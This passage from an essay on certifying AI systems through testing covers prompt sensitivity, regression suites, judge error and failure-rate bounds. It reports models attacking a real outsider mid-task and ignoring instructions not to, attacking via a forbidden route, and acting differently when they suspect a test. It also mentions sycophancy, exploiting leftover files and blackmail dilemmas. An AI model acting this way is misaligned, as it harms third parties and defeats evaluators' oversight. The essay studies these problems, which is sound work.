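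Qin and colleagues also examined how groups of words in a prompt jointly influenced the output. Small edits could severely disrupt this pattern of influence even when the final answer stayed the same. Two correct answers may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may have reached the second very differently.

Repeating a test can also give false reassurance. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave several models the same data on gene activity and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two requests that meant nearly the same thing. Depending on the model, the two lists overlapped almost completely or hardly at all. The lists could differ even when a model answered each request very consistently. A tester who repeated only one of the requests would have called such a model reliable.

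Testers could manage this more easily if they knew in advance which wordings cause trouble. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier research in which even strong open models did much worse on their worst prompts, which were often unpredictable. This puts a certifier in roughly the same position as a toaster tester who doesn't know whether high or low voltage is harder on the insulation.

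### Asking a model and watching it work

Context can matter even more than wording, and the evidence for this comes from recent, very capable models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated that the targeted developer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the developer.

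With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it carry on, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that the attack would harm real people.

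Most test cases in a typical chatbot suite are questions. Mythos 5 would have scored well on questions about whether it is acceptable to attack a stranger, but the certifier would have learned very little from those scores about its behavior in the middle of a long task.

Smaller differences in context also matter in ordinary conversation. In April 2026, AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot might correct a false claim about red wine when a customer asks about it neutrally, but agree with the claim when the customer already sounds convinced.

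### Surroundings without walls

A toaster standard can describe the conditions in a kitchen, but describing every input an AI system might receive is much harder. Adelard points out that a complete specification would have to give the correct response to every possible input. If someone could write such a specification, ordinary software could probably do the job without AI. Unexpected behavior is also more likely on inputs that were rare in the training data, such as those that arrive when another part of the system has failed.

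The July exercise included such a situation. In some challenges, AISI's instructions mistakenly barred models from the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack along the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions. Real customers give impossible instructions fairly often, but AISI hadn't set out to test how models handle them.

An AI system can also pass a test only because of the conditions it was tested in. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5's written reasons for holding back were mostly about harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might well go ahead where an attack is easier,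 but a certificate that recorded only the number of attacks would give the two models the same result.

A certifier can reduce the range of situations an AI system must handle by narrowing the use it certifies. A chatbot that only reports the status of a claim will face far fewer situations than one that discusses symptoms. UL's letter also recommends "hard limits" to stop an AI system from doing harm as it nears the edge of its intended conditions. But people can type anything into a text box, and some will deliberately try to make the system misbehave, which isn't a problem toaster tests have to cover.

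A fixed design is probably the easiest of the five assumptions to restore, because a developer can store one version of a system and agree not to alter it, though few do so for long. Changing an AI system requires more testing than changing a toaster. If a maker replaces a toaster's cord, an engineer can test the cord alone, because the heating element works as before. Adelard warns that retraining a model to correct one error can affect its behaviour on every input and is likely to introduce new errors, so all the tests need repeating.

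### Products that recognise a test

The best-known case of a product behaving differently under test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars with software that could recognise an emissions test. The software used clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, because a car on laboratory rollers follows a fixed schedule of speeds and nobody needs to steer. It ran the emission controls fully when it detected a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose the difference between test and road emissions by measuring the exhaust while they drove.

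Volkswagen put that software in its cars on purpose, but an AI model may learn in training to recognise tests and act differently in them without its developer intending it. Tests also contain plenty of clues that a model could use to recognise them. In 2026 AISI placed an open-source AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide from it where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

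The 100 simulated exercises show how this can affect a test result. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of its runs, against 0.3 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. Anthropic, which studied the incident separately, suggested that better training may have contributed. Better training and suspicion of a test could both have lowered the rates, and the rates alone can't show how much each contributed.

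More direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

Models also seem to be increasingly aware of being tested. Anthropic's investigators reviewed models' behaviour in audits using tools that read the models' internal activity. They judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the company gave little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour,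 or in which direction.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of the simulated exercises. In 89 per cent of its runs, it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If it acted because it believed nobody could be hurt, the test may exaggerate the danger. In the real incident, however, Mythos 5 treated a living person as part of the exercise. When researchers later asked the models whether the developer was real, every clearly invalid argument the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They suspect that the models are biased towards conclusions that let them finish their task.

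In the Volkswagen case, the regulator at least knew that the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but an AI certifier may not know whether a test makes the system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Testers now detect this awareness mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, where models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated about being tested. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their suspicions, so a transcript that doesn't mention testing will become weaker evidence that the model suspected nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued an attempt to sabotage safety research in tests published in April 2026, but AISI still advised caution, partly because models were becoming more aware of being evaluated.

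### Software and drugs also vary

A defender of AI certification could ask why AI should have to meet a higher standard when people already approve many things whose effects depend on circumstances. A program may work with one file and crash on the next. A drug may cure one patient and give another a rash, and regulators still approve it if the benefits are large enough.

An AI system shouldn't have to be free of failures to be certified. A certificate could reasonably state that harmful answers are rare in a particular use, just as a drug's label lists its side effects. Variation from run to run is no great obstacle, since a tester can repeat each test case and count the failures. But the comparison between software and drugs has limits.

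Most everyday programs, such as word processors, have no safety certificate. When software controls something dangerous, approval normally depends on much more than tests. Adelard describes how engineers can inspect the design, trace each requirement through to the code and remove faults when they find them. Engineers can't trace a requirement through an AI model's weights to its behaviour in the same way, so the tester has to treat the model largely as a black box.

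Drugs are a closer match, because regulators often approve them on the basis of trials without fully understanding how they work. But a trial recruits patients who broadly resemble the people who will take the drug, and the approval names a condition and a dose. Test cases that a developer has collected from past failures don't represent future users in this way. The molecule also stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, and drugs have no equivalent of the attackers who search for rare prompts that make a chatbot misbehave.

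Medical trials have a similar problem, because patients and doctors behave differently when they know who is getting the real drug. Researchers deal with this by not telling either group. A certifier could try the same with AI by making its tests look exactly like real use, though this gets harder as models get better at noticing the difference.

The search for harm also continues after a drug is approved. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after American regulators had approved it, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The approach used for drugs could fit an insurer's chatbot fairly well if the certifier sampled real customers' questions, tested the version customers would use and kept counting failures after release. It fits an agent like Mythos 5 much less well, because the agent chooses many of its own next steps, and a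 tester can't sample in advance from situations the agent will create.

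## How is a regression suite built from deployment failures, and how does it go stale?

A developer who can't predict which inputs will cause failures can at least collect the ones that already have. Many test cases in a regression suite come from complaints.

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the reply linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full fare, applied for the reduction and was turned down. In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the reply. An employee admitted that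 the reply contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. A year later the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Suppose the chatbot ran on a language model, and the airline wanted to be sure that no later version would make the same promise.

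### From a complaint to a test case

Engineers first try to reproduce the failure. They need the customer's exact question, the earlier conversation, the version of the system and any documents it consulted, and a screenshot of the reply supplies only part of that. In SE Radio's *Jacob Visovatti and Conner Goodrum on Testing ML Models for Enterprise Products*, two engineers from the speech-technology company Deepgram say they check whether the fault lies in the customer's request, the surrounding software or the model, and try to reproduce it under many different conditions. The airline's chatbot might have retrieved an outdated policy page, or the model might have invented the 90 days. These faults need different repairs, but the same test case can check both.

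Reproducing a deployment failure can take a while. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming agent, intending to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that the bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own daily use. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the problem.

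Next, an engineer shortens the case. If the original conversation had twelve messages, the engineer deletes one, runs the rest, and leaves the deleted message out if the false promise still appears. Repeating this gives a short case that takes little compute to run and is easier to diagnose. When outputs vary, one good reply after a deletion doesn't prove the deleted message mattered, so the engineer has to run each shortened version several times.

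Some failures also disappear if the test conversation is too short. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one test, a customer asked for the total, asked two questions about caffeine, and then confirmed the order. The agent could lose track of which order the customer meant. A test case without the caffeine questions would have missed the fault.

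The engineer also needs a rule for what counts as a pass. For the refund case, one rule is that the reply must not offer the reduced fare to someone who has already travelled. A chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss refunds at all, so the suite also needs a case where the customer hasn't travelled yet and does qualify. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pairing cases this way, and suggests that a rule is clear enough when two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

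If the system can issue refunds itself, the rule should cover what it did as well as what it wrote. In Anthropic's example of a refund agent, a program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. The program also checks that the refund appears in the company's records, since an agent can report a refund it never made. Another model grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

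Pass rules are often wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known simulated customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. On a different benchmark, the same model's score rose from 42 to 95 per cent after researchers corrected the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. Most of the failures a certifier recorded on the original version would therefore have come from the grading, the tasks or the set-up.

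The engineer then writes variants. Some change only the wording, for example by adding typos or leaving out the word "bereavement". Others change the facts, so the customer asks about a cancelled hotel or a lost bag. If the chatbot passes the reworded cases but invents a promise about the bag, the repair fixed the bereavement answer but not the wider problem of inventing promises.

Finally, the engineer stores the case with its date, its origin and the policy it relies on, and the developer runs it on every later version. In Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a piece of training material, the team responsible for an incident writes a test that stays in the suite. The suite runs on a schedule and whenever someone edits the files that steer the agent. If an edit lowers the pass rate, someone must review the edit before it takes effect.

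A new model is a reason to rerun the suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) also lists changes to the prompts, the document search and the documents themselves. *Evaluate*, part of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's government standard for AI, makes formal testing the basis for deciding whether to deploy a system.

A suite can block a release only if someone has connected it to the release decision. Zhang and colleagues found that the coffee agent had an automated judge and a release check, but that the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed conditions. In 220 test conversations, the judge flagged a suspected bug 125 times, and the release check failed none of them.

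### Sharing cases between companies

A certifier that tests many companies' systems, as testers do under the AI-agent standard AIUC-1, could combine their failures in one suite. This helps most with rare failures. Suppose that chatbots built on a certain model invent a right to a refund once in every million conversations. A company with 100,000 conversations a year would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this in a given year. Fifty such companies would together average five cases a year, with a less than 1 per cent chance of having none. Once one customer had complained, the certifier could check all fifty systems for the problem.

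The calculation assumes that somebody notices and reports the failure, and that the systems share the fault. Companies using the same model may well share many faults, but an outdated document on one airline's server would affect only that airline.

Pooling also creates privacy problems. A complaint about a bereavement fare may contain a name, a ticket number and news of a death. Goodrum said that some of Deepgram's customers can't share data at all because of European privacy law or American health-privacy law. In such cases, Deepgram's staff create synthetic examples that resemble the real ones. If an odd phrase caused the failure, the synthetic example may leave it out. An engineer can check by running the example on the old, faulty version of the system, where it should still fail. A model trained on pooled cases might also reveal one customer's information to another. Visovatti said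 Deepgram had never had that exact problem, and that it keeps customised models separate to prevent it.

Rules also differ between companies. Another airline might accept bereavement claims after travel, so the reply that cost Air Canada $650.88 would be correct there. A shared test case therefore needs a blank for the company's policy, which someone has to fill in and keep current.

Rivals would learn a lot from a list of a competitor's failures, as would anyone hoping to trick the chatbot. The certifier could keep the cases secret and publish only the results, but a developer can't easily fix a failure it isn't allowed to see. A reasonable compromise would be to show each company only the cases its own system failed, though over time companies would still collect much of the suite.

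Makers of automated vehicles already share test scenarios. Safety Pool, a database opened in 2021 by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, holds scenarios that different companies can run in simulators. They describe road layouts, weather and the movements of other road users. One might have a car cutting in 20 metres ahead on a wet motorway.

Building tests from deployment failures works better for driving than for customer service. An engineer can reduce a recorded near miss to positions and speeds, which removes most of the personal information. The exact words of a customer's complaint may be what caused the failure, so changing them to remove personal information could make the test useless. A collision also counts as a failure for every carmaker, even though traffic laws vary. Testers can often make a driving scenario harder in an obvious way, such as shortening the gap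 between vehicles to 15 metres, but nobody knows how to make a question about refunds harder in a similar way.

Fixed recordings cause problems in both kinds of test. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original did, the other drivers in the recording no longer behave sensibly. Likewise, a customer's stored third message may make no sense if a new version of the chatbot gives a different second reply. Anthropic describes using another model to play the customer, which solves this problem but makes the test less repeatable.

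### Passing by luck

When a system's answers vary, one clean run is weak evidence that a failure is gone. Suppose the chatbot still makes the refund promise in 10 per cent of runs. Its chance of passing *n* independent runs is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 runs and 4.7 per cent for 29. An engineer who wants the chance of a lucky pass to be below 5 per cent therefore needs 29 clean runs of this one case.

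| How often the case fails | Chance of passing one run | Chance of passing ten runs | Clean runs needed to bring luck below 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |

Running 200 test cases 29 times each takes 5,800 runs. This is practical for short questions, but it may not be for an agent that works for an hour on each task. In that case, a developer might repeat only the tests for the failures that would do the most harm.

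Developers sometimes report pass@k, a more flattering measure that counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This makes sense for a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, but a customer with a refund question gets one answer per question and needs it to be right every time. The measure that fits the customer's case is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time has only about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

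Repeating tests also matters for today's strongest models. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They set the temperature to zero wherever the developer allowed it. Agents that could do a task still often failed to do it consistently. Over two years, reliability had improved only slightly, much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

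A release rule can also be too strict. If each of 200 cases independently fails 1 per cent of the time, a single run of the suite has an 87 per cent chance of at least one failure. A rule that blocks any version with a single failure would reject most releases of a fairly good system, and engineers might start rerunning the suite until it passed. To prevent this, a certifier would need to set the number of runs and the permitted number of failures beforehand.

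The calculations above also hold only if each run starts fresh. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading files left over from its earlier attempts. Results can also vary from day to day. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check of Claude models, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that a silent change to the provider's infrastructure was the cause, but two runs can't rule out ordinary variation.

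### When the judge is wrong

These calculations hold only if the judge's verdicts are correct. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are bad, and an AI judge accepts 98 per cent of the good replies and flags 70 per cent of the bad ones. It will flag 14 bad replies, miss six and wrongly flag about 20 good ones. The reviewer gets about 34 flagged replies, most of them good, and the reported pass rate is 96.6 per cent when the true rate is 98 per cent.

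*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct such a pass rate using the judge's two accuracy rates:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate + share of bad replies caught − 1) ÷ (share of good replies accepted + share of bad replies caught − 1)

Here that is (0.966 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.70 − 1), or about 98 per cent. To use the formula, people must first label a sample of replies so that the tester knows how often the judge errs. Even then, the formula corrects only the total and doesn't identify the six bad replies that got through, one of which might be the refund promise.

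False alarms become a bigger nuisance as a product improves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated judges at MagicSchool, an education company. Real failures had become so rare that a false-alarm rate of even 1 per cent could overwhelm the people checking the alarms. The company made its judges more lenient, and tested them on severe failures that they should always catch to make sure they weren't too lenient. For some critical checks, it used a panel of judges and let a reply through if any one of them passed it.

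The automated check on the coffee-ordering agent made the more dangerous error, which is to miss real defects. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check caught two. In a later batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the check caught none. This was partly because it scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, with no category for an order that contained the wrong items. Of 114 notes that described problems with orders or confirmations, it filed 113 under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues also found that several defects returned after engineers had fixed them, and the check missed those too. The researchers work for the company that built the agent. They chose conversations likely to cause trouble, so the check would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

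Human reviewers also miss defects. When two reviewers separately examined 80 of these conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and only eight conversations were on both lists.

A clean result means only that these known failures did not recur in these runs, as far as the judge could tell. It does not give the chatbot's failure rate.

### Updates that repair some answers and break others

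As Adelard warned, retraining a model to fix the refund promise may break something else. Norvig summed up this problem with machine learning as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in his 2016 slides, *Verification and Validation of AI Software*. Researchers have since measured it by counting the questions that an old version answered correctly but a new version gets wrong.

These losses can be much larger than the change in the average score. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), researchers replaced the language model BERT with a larger version. On one task, the share of newly wrong answers was about eight times the net gain in accuracy. Even retraining the same model from a different random starting point made some correct answers wrong.

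More recent models also regress when updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 points, but on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. Qwen3 also missed a simple general-knowledge question that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, it chose the howler monkey instead of the blue whale.

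A model can seem to get worse on a question by chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each model 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, and looked for changes too large to be ordinary variation. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points, but while scores improved on roughly a tenth of the questions, they fell on another tenth. The newer model did better in economics, law and psychology but worse in physics. For Qwen, scores improved on about 15 per cent of the questions and fell on 13 per cent, though chance could account for the number that fell.

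Cacioli also checked what a tester would have seen if they had asked the two Llama models each question only once. This comparison missed 42 per cent of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes it reported were not reliable. A certifier that ran each test case once before and once after an update could easily misidentify which cases the update had changed.

Both studies used fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger models may lose fewer easy questions. But companies also change the software around a model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measured what happens when a developer replaces the part of a system that finds relevant documents. On one set of about 6,500 questions, two newer search models each missed the relevant passage for a little over 2 per cent of the questions where the old one had found it. Most of these misses did no visible harm, often because the system had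 already been answering wrongly, but 17 to 21 per cent of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. That is about one question in 200 to 270, which is easy to overlook in an average score but could cost a company money if the question is about refunds.

Developers want to know in advance which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of three examples, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one got right.

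A regression suite built from past failures doesn't require its builders to predict new ones, but it can detect only the regressions it has cases for. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction for Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. The change had passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

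### Tuning to the test

A suite becomes less informative as developers use it, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer writes 20 equally good versions of a chatbot's instructions, each of which passes 90 of 100 test cases on average. Through luck alone, the best score will typically be about 95 or 96. The developer releases that version, but it will still pass only about 90 per cent of similar cases when customers use it.

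Training on the test, or on cases very like it, can have a stronger effect. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. The researchers then generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant behaved well.

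That lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations, so the test result alone would have overstated the improvement.

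The researchers got better results by training on conversations in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

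Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases sensible for a narrow fault, such as a single trick for getting round a model's safeguards. It is riskier when a failed test is a symptom of a broader fault, because the training can remove the symptom and leave the cause. A certifier looking at the refund chatbot would not know which kind of fault it had. If the developer had given it the wrong policy, correcting that policy would fix the fault completely. If the chatbot tends to invent terms whenever it lacks an answer, adding "no bereavement refunds after travel" to its instructions would fix the test case and little else.

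The certifier can protect some of the suite's value by keeping part of it secret and writing new variants for each round of testing. If a system scores much higher on the published cases than on the secret ones, that suggests it was tuned to the published cases. But when the certifier shows a developer a secret case to help fix a failure, that case becomes less useful for testing that developer's next version.

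### Old cases and new users

Cases also lose value as systems improve. Anthropic notes that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from about 30 per cent to over 80 per cent within a year. Once a system passes nearly everything, the score can't show whether the next version is better. Anthropic suggests moving such cases into the regression suite, where the developer wants a nearly perfect score.

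The defects that returned in the coffee agent are a reason to keep a case that every version has passed for years, though perhaps to run it less often. Other old cases need correcting. If Air Canada began accepting bereavement claims after travel, a test that failed the chatbot for saying so would block the better version.

Customers start doing things the suite doesn't cover. They might send photographs of receipts instead of typing, or let their own AI agents argue for refunds. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they no longer match real usage, and recommends that teams keep reading real conversations and monitoring the live system.

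New complaints help keep a suite current, but they overrepresent failures that users notice. Moffatt complained because the chatbot had promised money that the airline then refused to pay. If the chatbot had wrongly told a customer that no reduced fare existed, the customer would probably have paid full price and never discovered the error, so no engineer would have heard about it or written a test for it.

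## How low a failure rate can a clean test record support?

Suppose a supplier runs the insurer's chatbot for many companies, and it answers a million questions a day. A certifier draws 3,000 of those questions at random, and the chatbot answers every one acceptably. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 questions would usually pass this test. A chatbot that fails once in 100 would almost certainly fail the test, so a clean record rules out high failure rates, and a short calculation gives the cut-off.

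### The rule of three

The calculation for repeated runs of one test case also works for random questions. If the failure rate is *p*, the chatbot passes *n* independent questions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean cases, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the system answers a million questions a day, that record is compatible with up to about 1,000 failures a day.

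The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the certifier had reason to believe before the test.

A test record with a few failures still supports an upper bound on the failure rate. With one failure in 3,000 cases the bound rises to about 1 in 630, and with two to about 1 in 480. But the certifier has to set the number of cases beforehand, or a tester could stop while the record happened to be clean.

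*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that developers of fine-tuned models publish the bound next to the record, along with who chose the number of runs. Small clean records look much weaker with the bound beside them. Even at the less demanding 90 per cent confidence level, five clean runs still allow a failure rate as high as about 37 per cent, and it takes 22 clean runs to bring the bound below 10 per cent.

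A record can also be clean because no tests ran. *Silent Success* (2026) describes an automated release check that passed software based on tests it had never run. The check counted violations, so running no tests gave a count of zero. The paper recommends reporting the number of cases with every verdict and adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", that blocks the release.

### Similar cases, a weak judge and long tasks

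The rule of three assumes 3,000 independent questions. Suppose the certifier instead wrote 300 questions in ten wordings each. A chatbot that handles one wording will probably handle the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine new questions would. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics called the design effect:

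design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases in a family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. For families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,000 cases count as about 1,580, and the bound rises to about 1 in 530, or 1,900 failures a day. If the ten wordings in each family always produced the same result, the 3,000 cases would count as 300, and the bound would be 1 in 100.

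Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures that could cluster. They would have to estimate it from an earlier version of the system or a similar one. Kaur also treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives two other reasons why tests can be correlated: inputs that cause failures often lie close together, and one error can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next error more likely. A chatbot that misunderstands a customer's second message may well go wrong on the third and fourth too, so it would be safer to count the whole conversation as one case.

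Published results don't always make clear what the testers counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card omitted the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate that between 0.3 and 3.1 per cent of such prompts could produce harmful output, but can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

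Next, suppose the judge never raises a false alarm but misses a fifth of failures. The observed failure rate is then 0.8 times the true rate, so the certifier has to divide the bound by 0.8. For 3,000 independent cases, the bound becomes 1 in 800. Accounting for the near-duplicates as well raises it to about 1 in 420, or 2,400 failures a day.

Even the 80 per cent figure is uncertain. If the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 69 per cent. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a statistical test for certifying language models and find that it weakens the test substantially. They also show that when the judge is poor, the certifier can get a better test by using a small set of human labels alone.

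False alarms make work for reviewers and make low failure rates hard to estimate. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of good replies and catches 80 per cent of bad ones. The judge would flag 1.08 per cent of replies if the chatbot's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, and 1 per cent if the chatbot were perfect. To tell these apart from the totals alone, the certifier would need tens of thousands of human labels to measure the judge's false-alarm rate precisely enough. Having people check the 30 or so replies that the judge flags takes much less work. Neither approach helps if the judge can't detect a whole class of failure, as with the coffee agent's check, which had no category for wrong orders. A clean record from such a judge puts no useful limit on how often those failures occur.

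Finally, many AI systems carry out long tasks, while a test case may cover only one step. If each step fails at most once in 420 times and a task has 20 steps, the chance that at least one step fails could be as high as 20 in 420, or nearly 5 per cent. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would fail the whole task less often.

| What the certifier assumes, added row by row | Upper bound | Failures a day in a million uses |
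|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent cases and a perfect judge | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The cases form 300 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 | 1 in 530 | 1,900 |
| The judge misses a fifth of failures | 1 in 420 | 2,400 |
| Each use is a task of 20 such steps | 1 in 21 | 47,000 |

The last row assumes that a step is no more likely to fail in the middle of a task than in a separate test, which isn't always true. For example, Mythos 5 usually recognised, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, and then carried on attacking. A certifier can avoid the assumption by testing 3,000 complete tasks, but if each takes an hour, the tests would need 3,000 hours of running time instead of a few minutes.

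For long tasks, the bound also depends on what happens after a setback. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of dangerous abilities, where a clean record means the agent never succeeded. Testers divide a task into milestones, start the agent just before each one and see whether it reaches it. In a test published in 2024, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

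Suppose a developer wants to claim that an agent with this record has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. If every setback sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports the claim for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the record supports the claim for only up to 10 attempts. Many agents can save their work and try again, so the limit of 10 is often the relevant one. Both limits also assume that the agent does no better from a position it reached itself than from one the testers prepared, and the tests don't check that assumption.

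### Why the bound fails for a regression suite

So far, the certifier has drawn questions from the operating profile. Most cases in a regression suite instead come from past failures, and engineers have already fixed the system to pass them.

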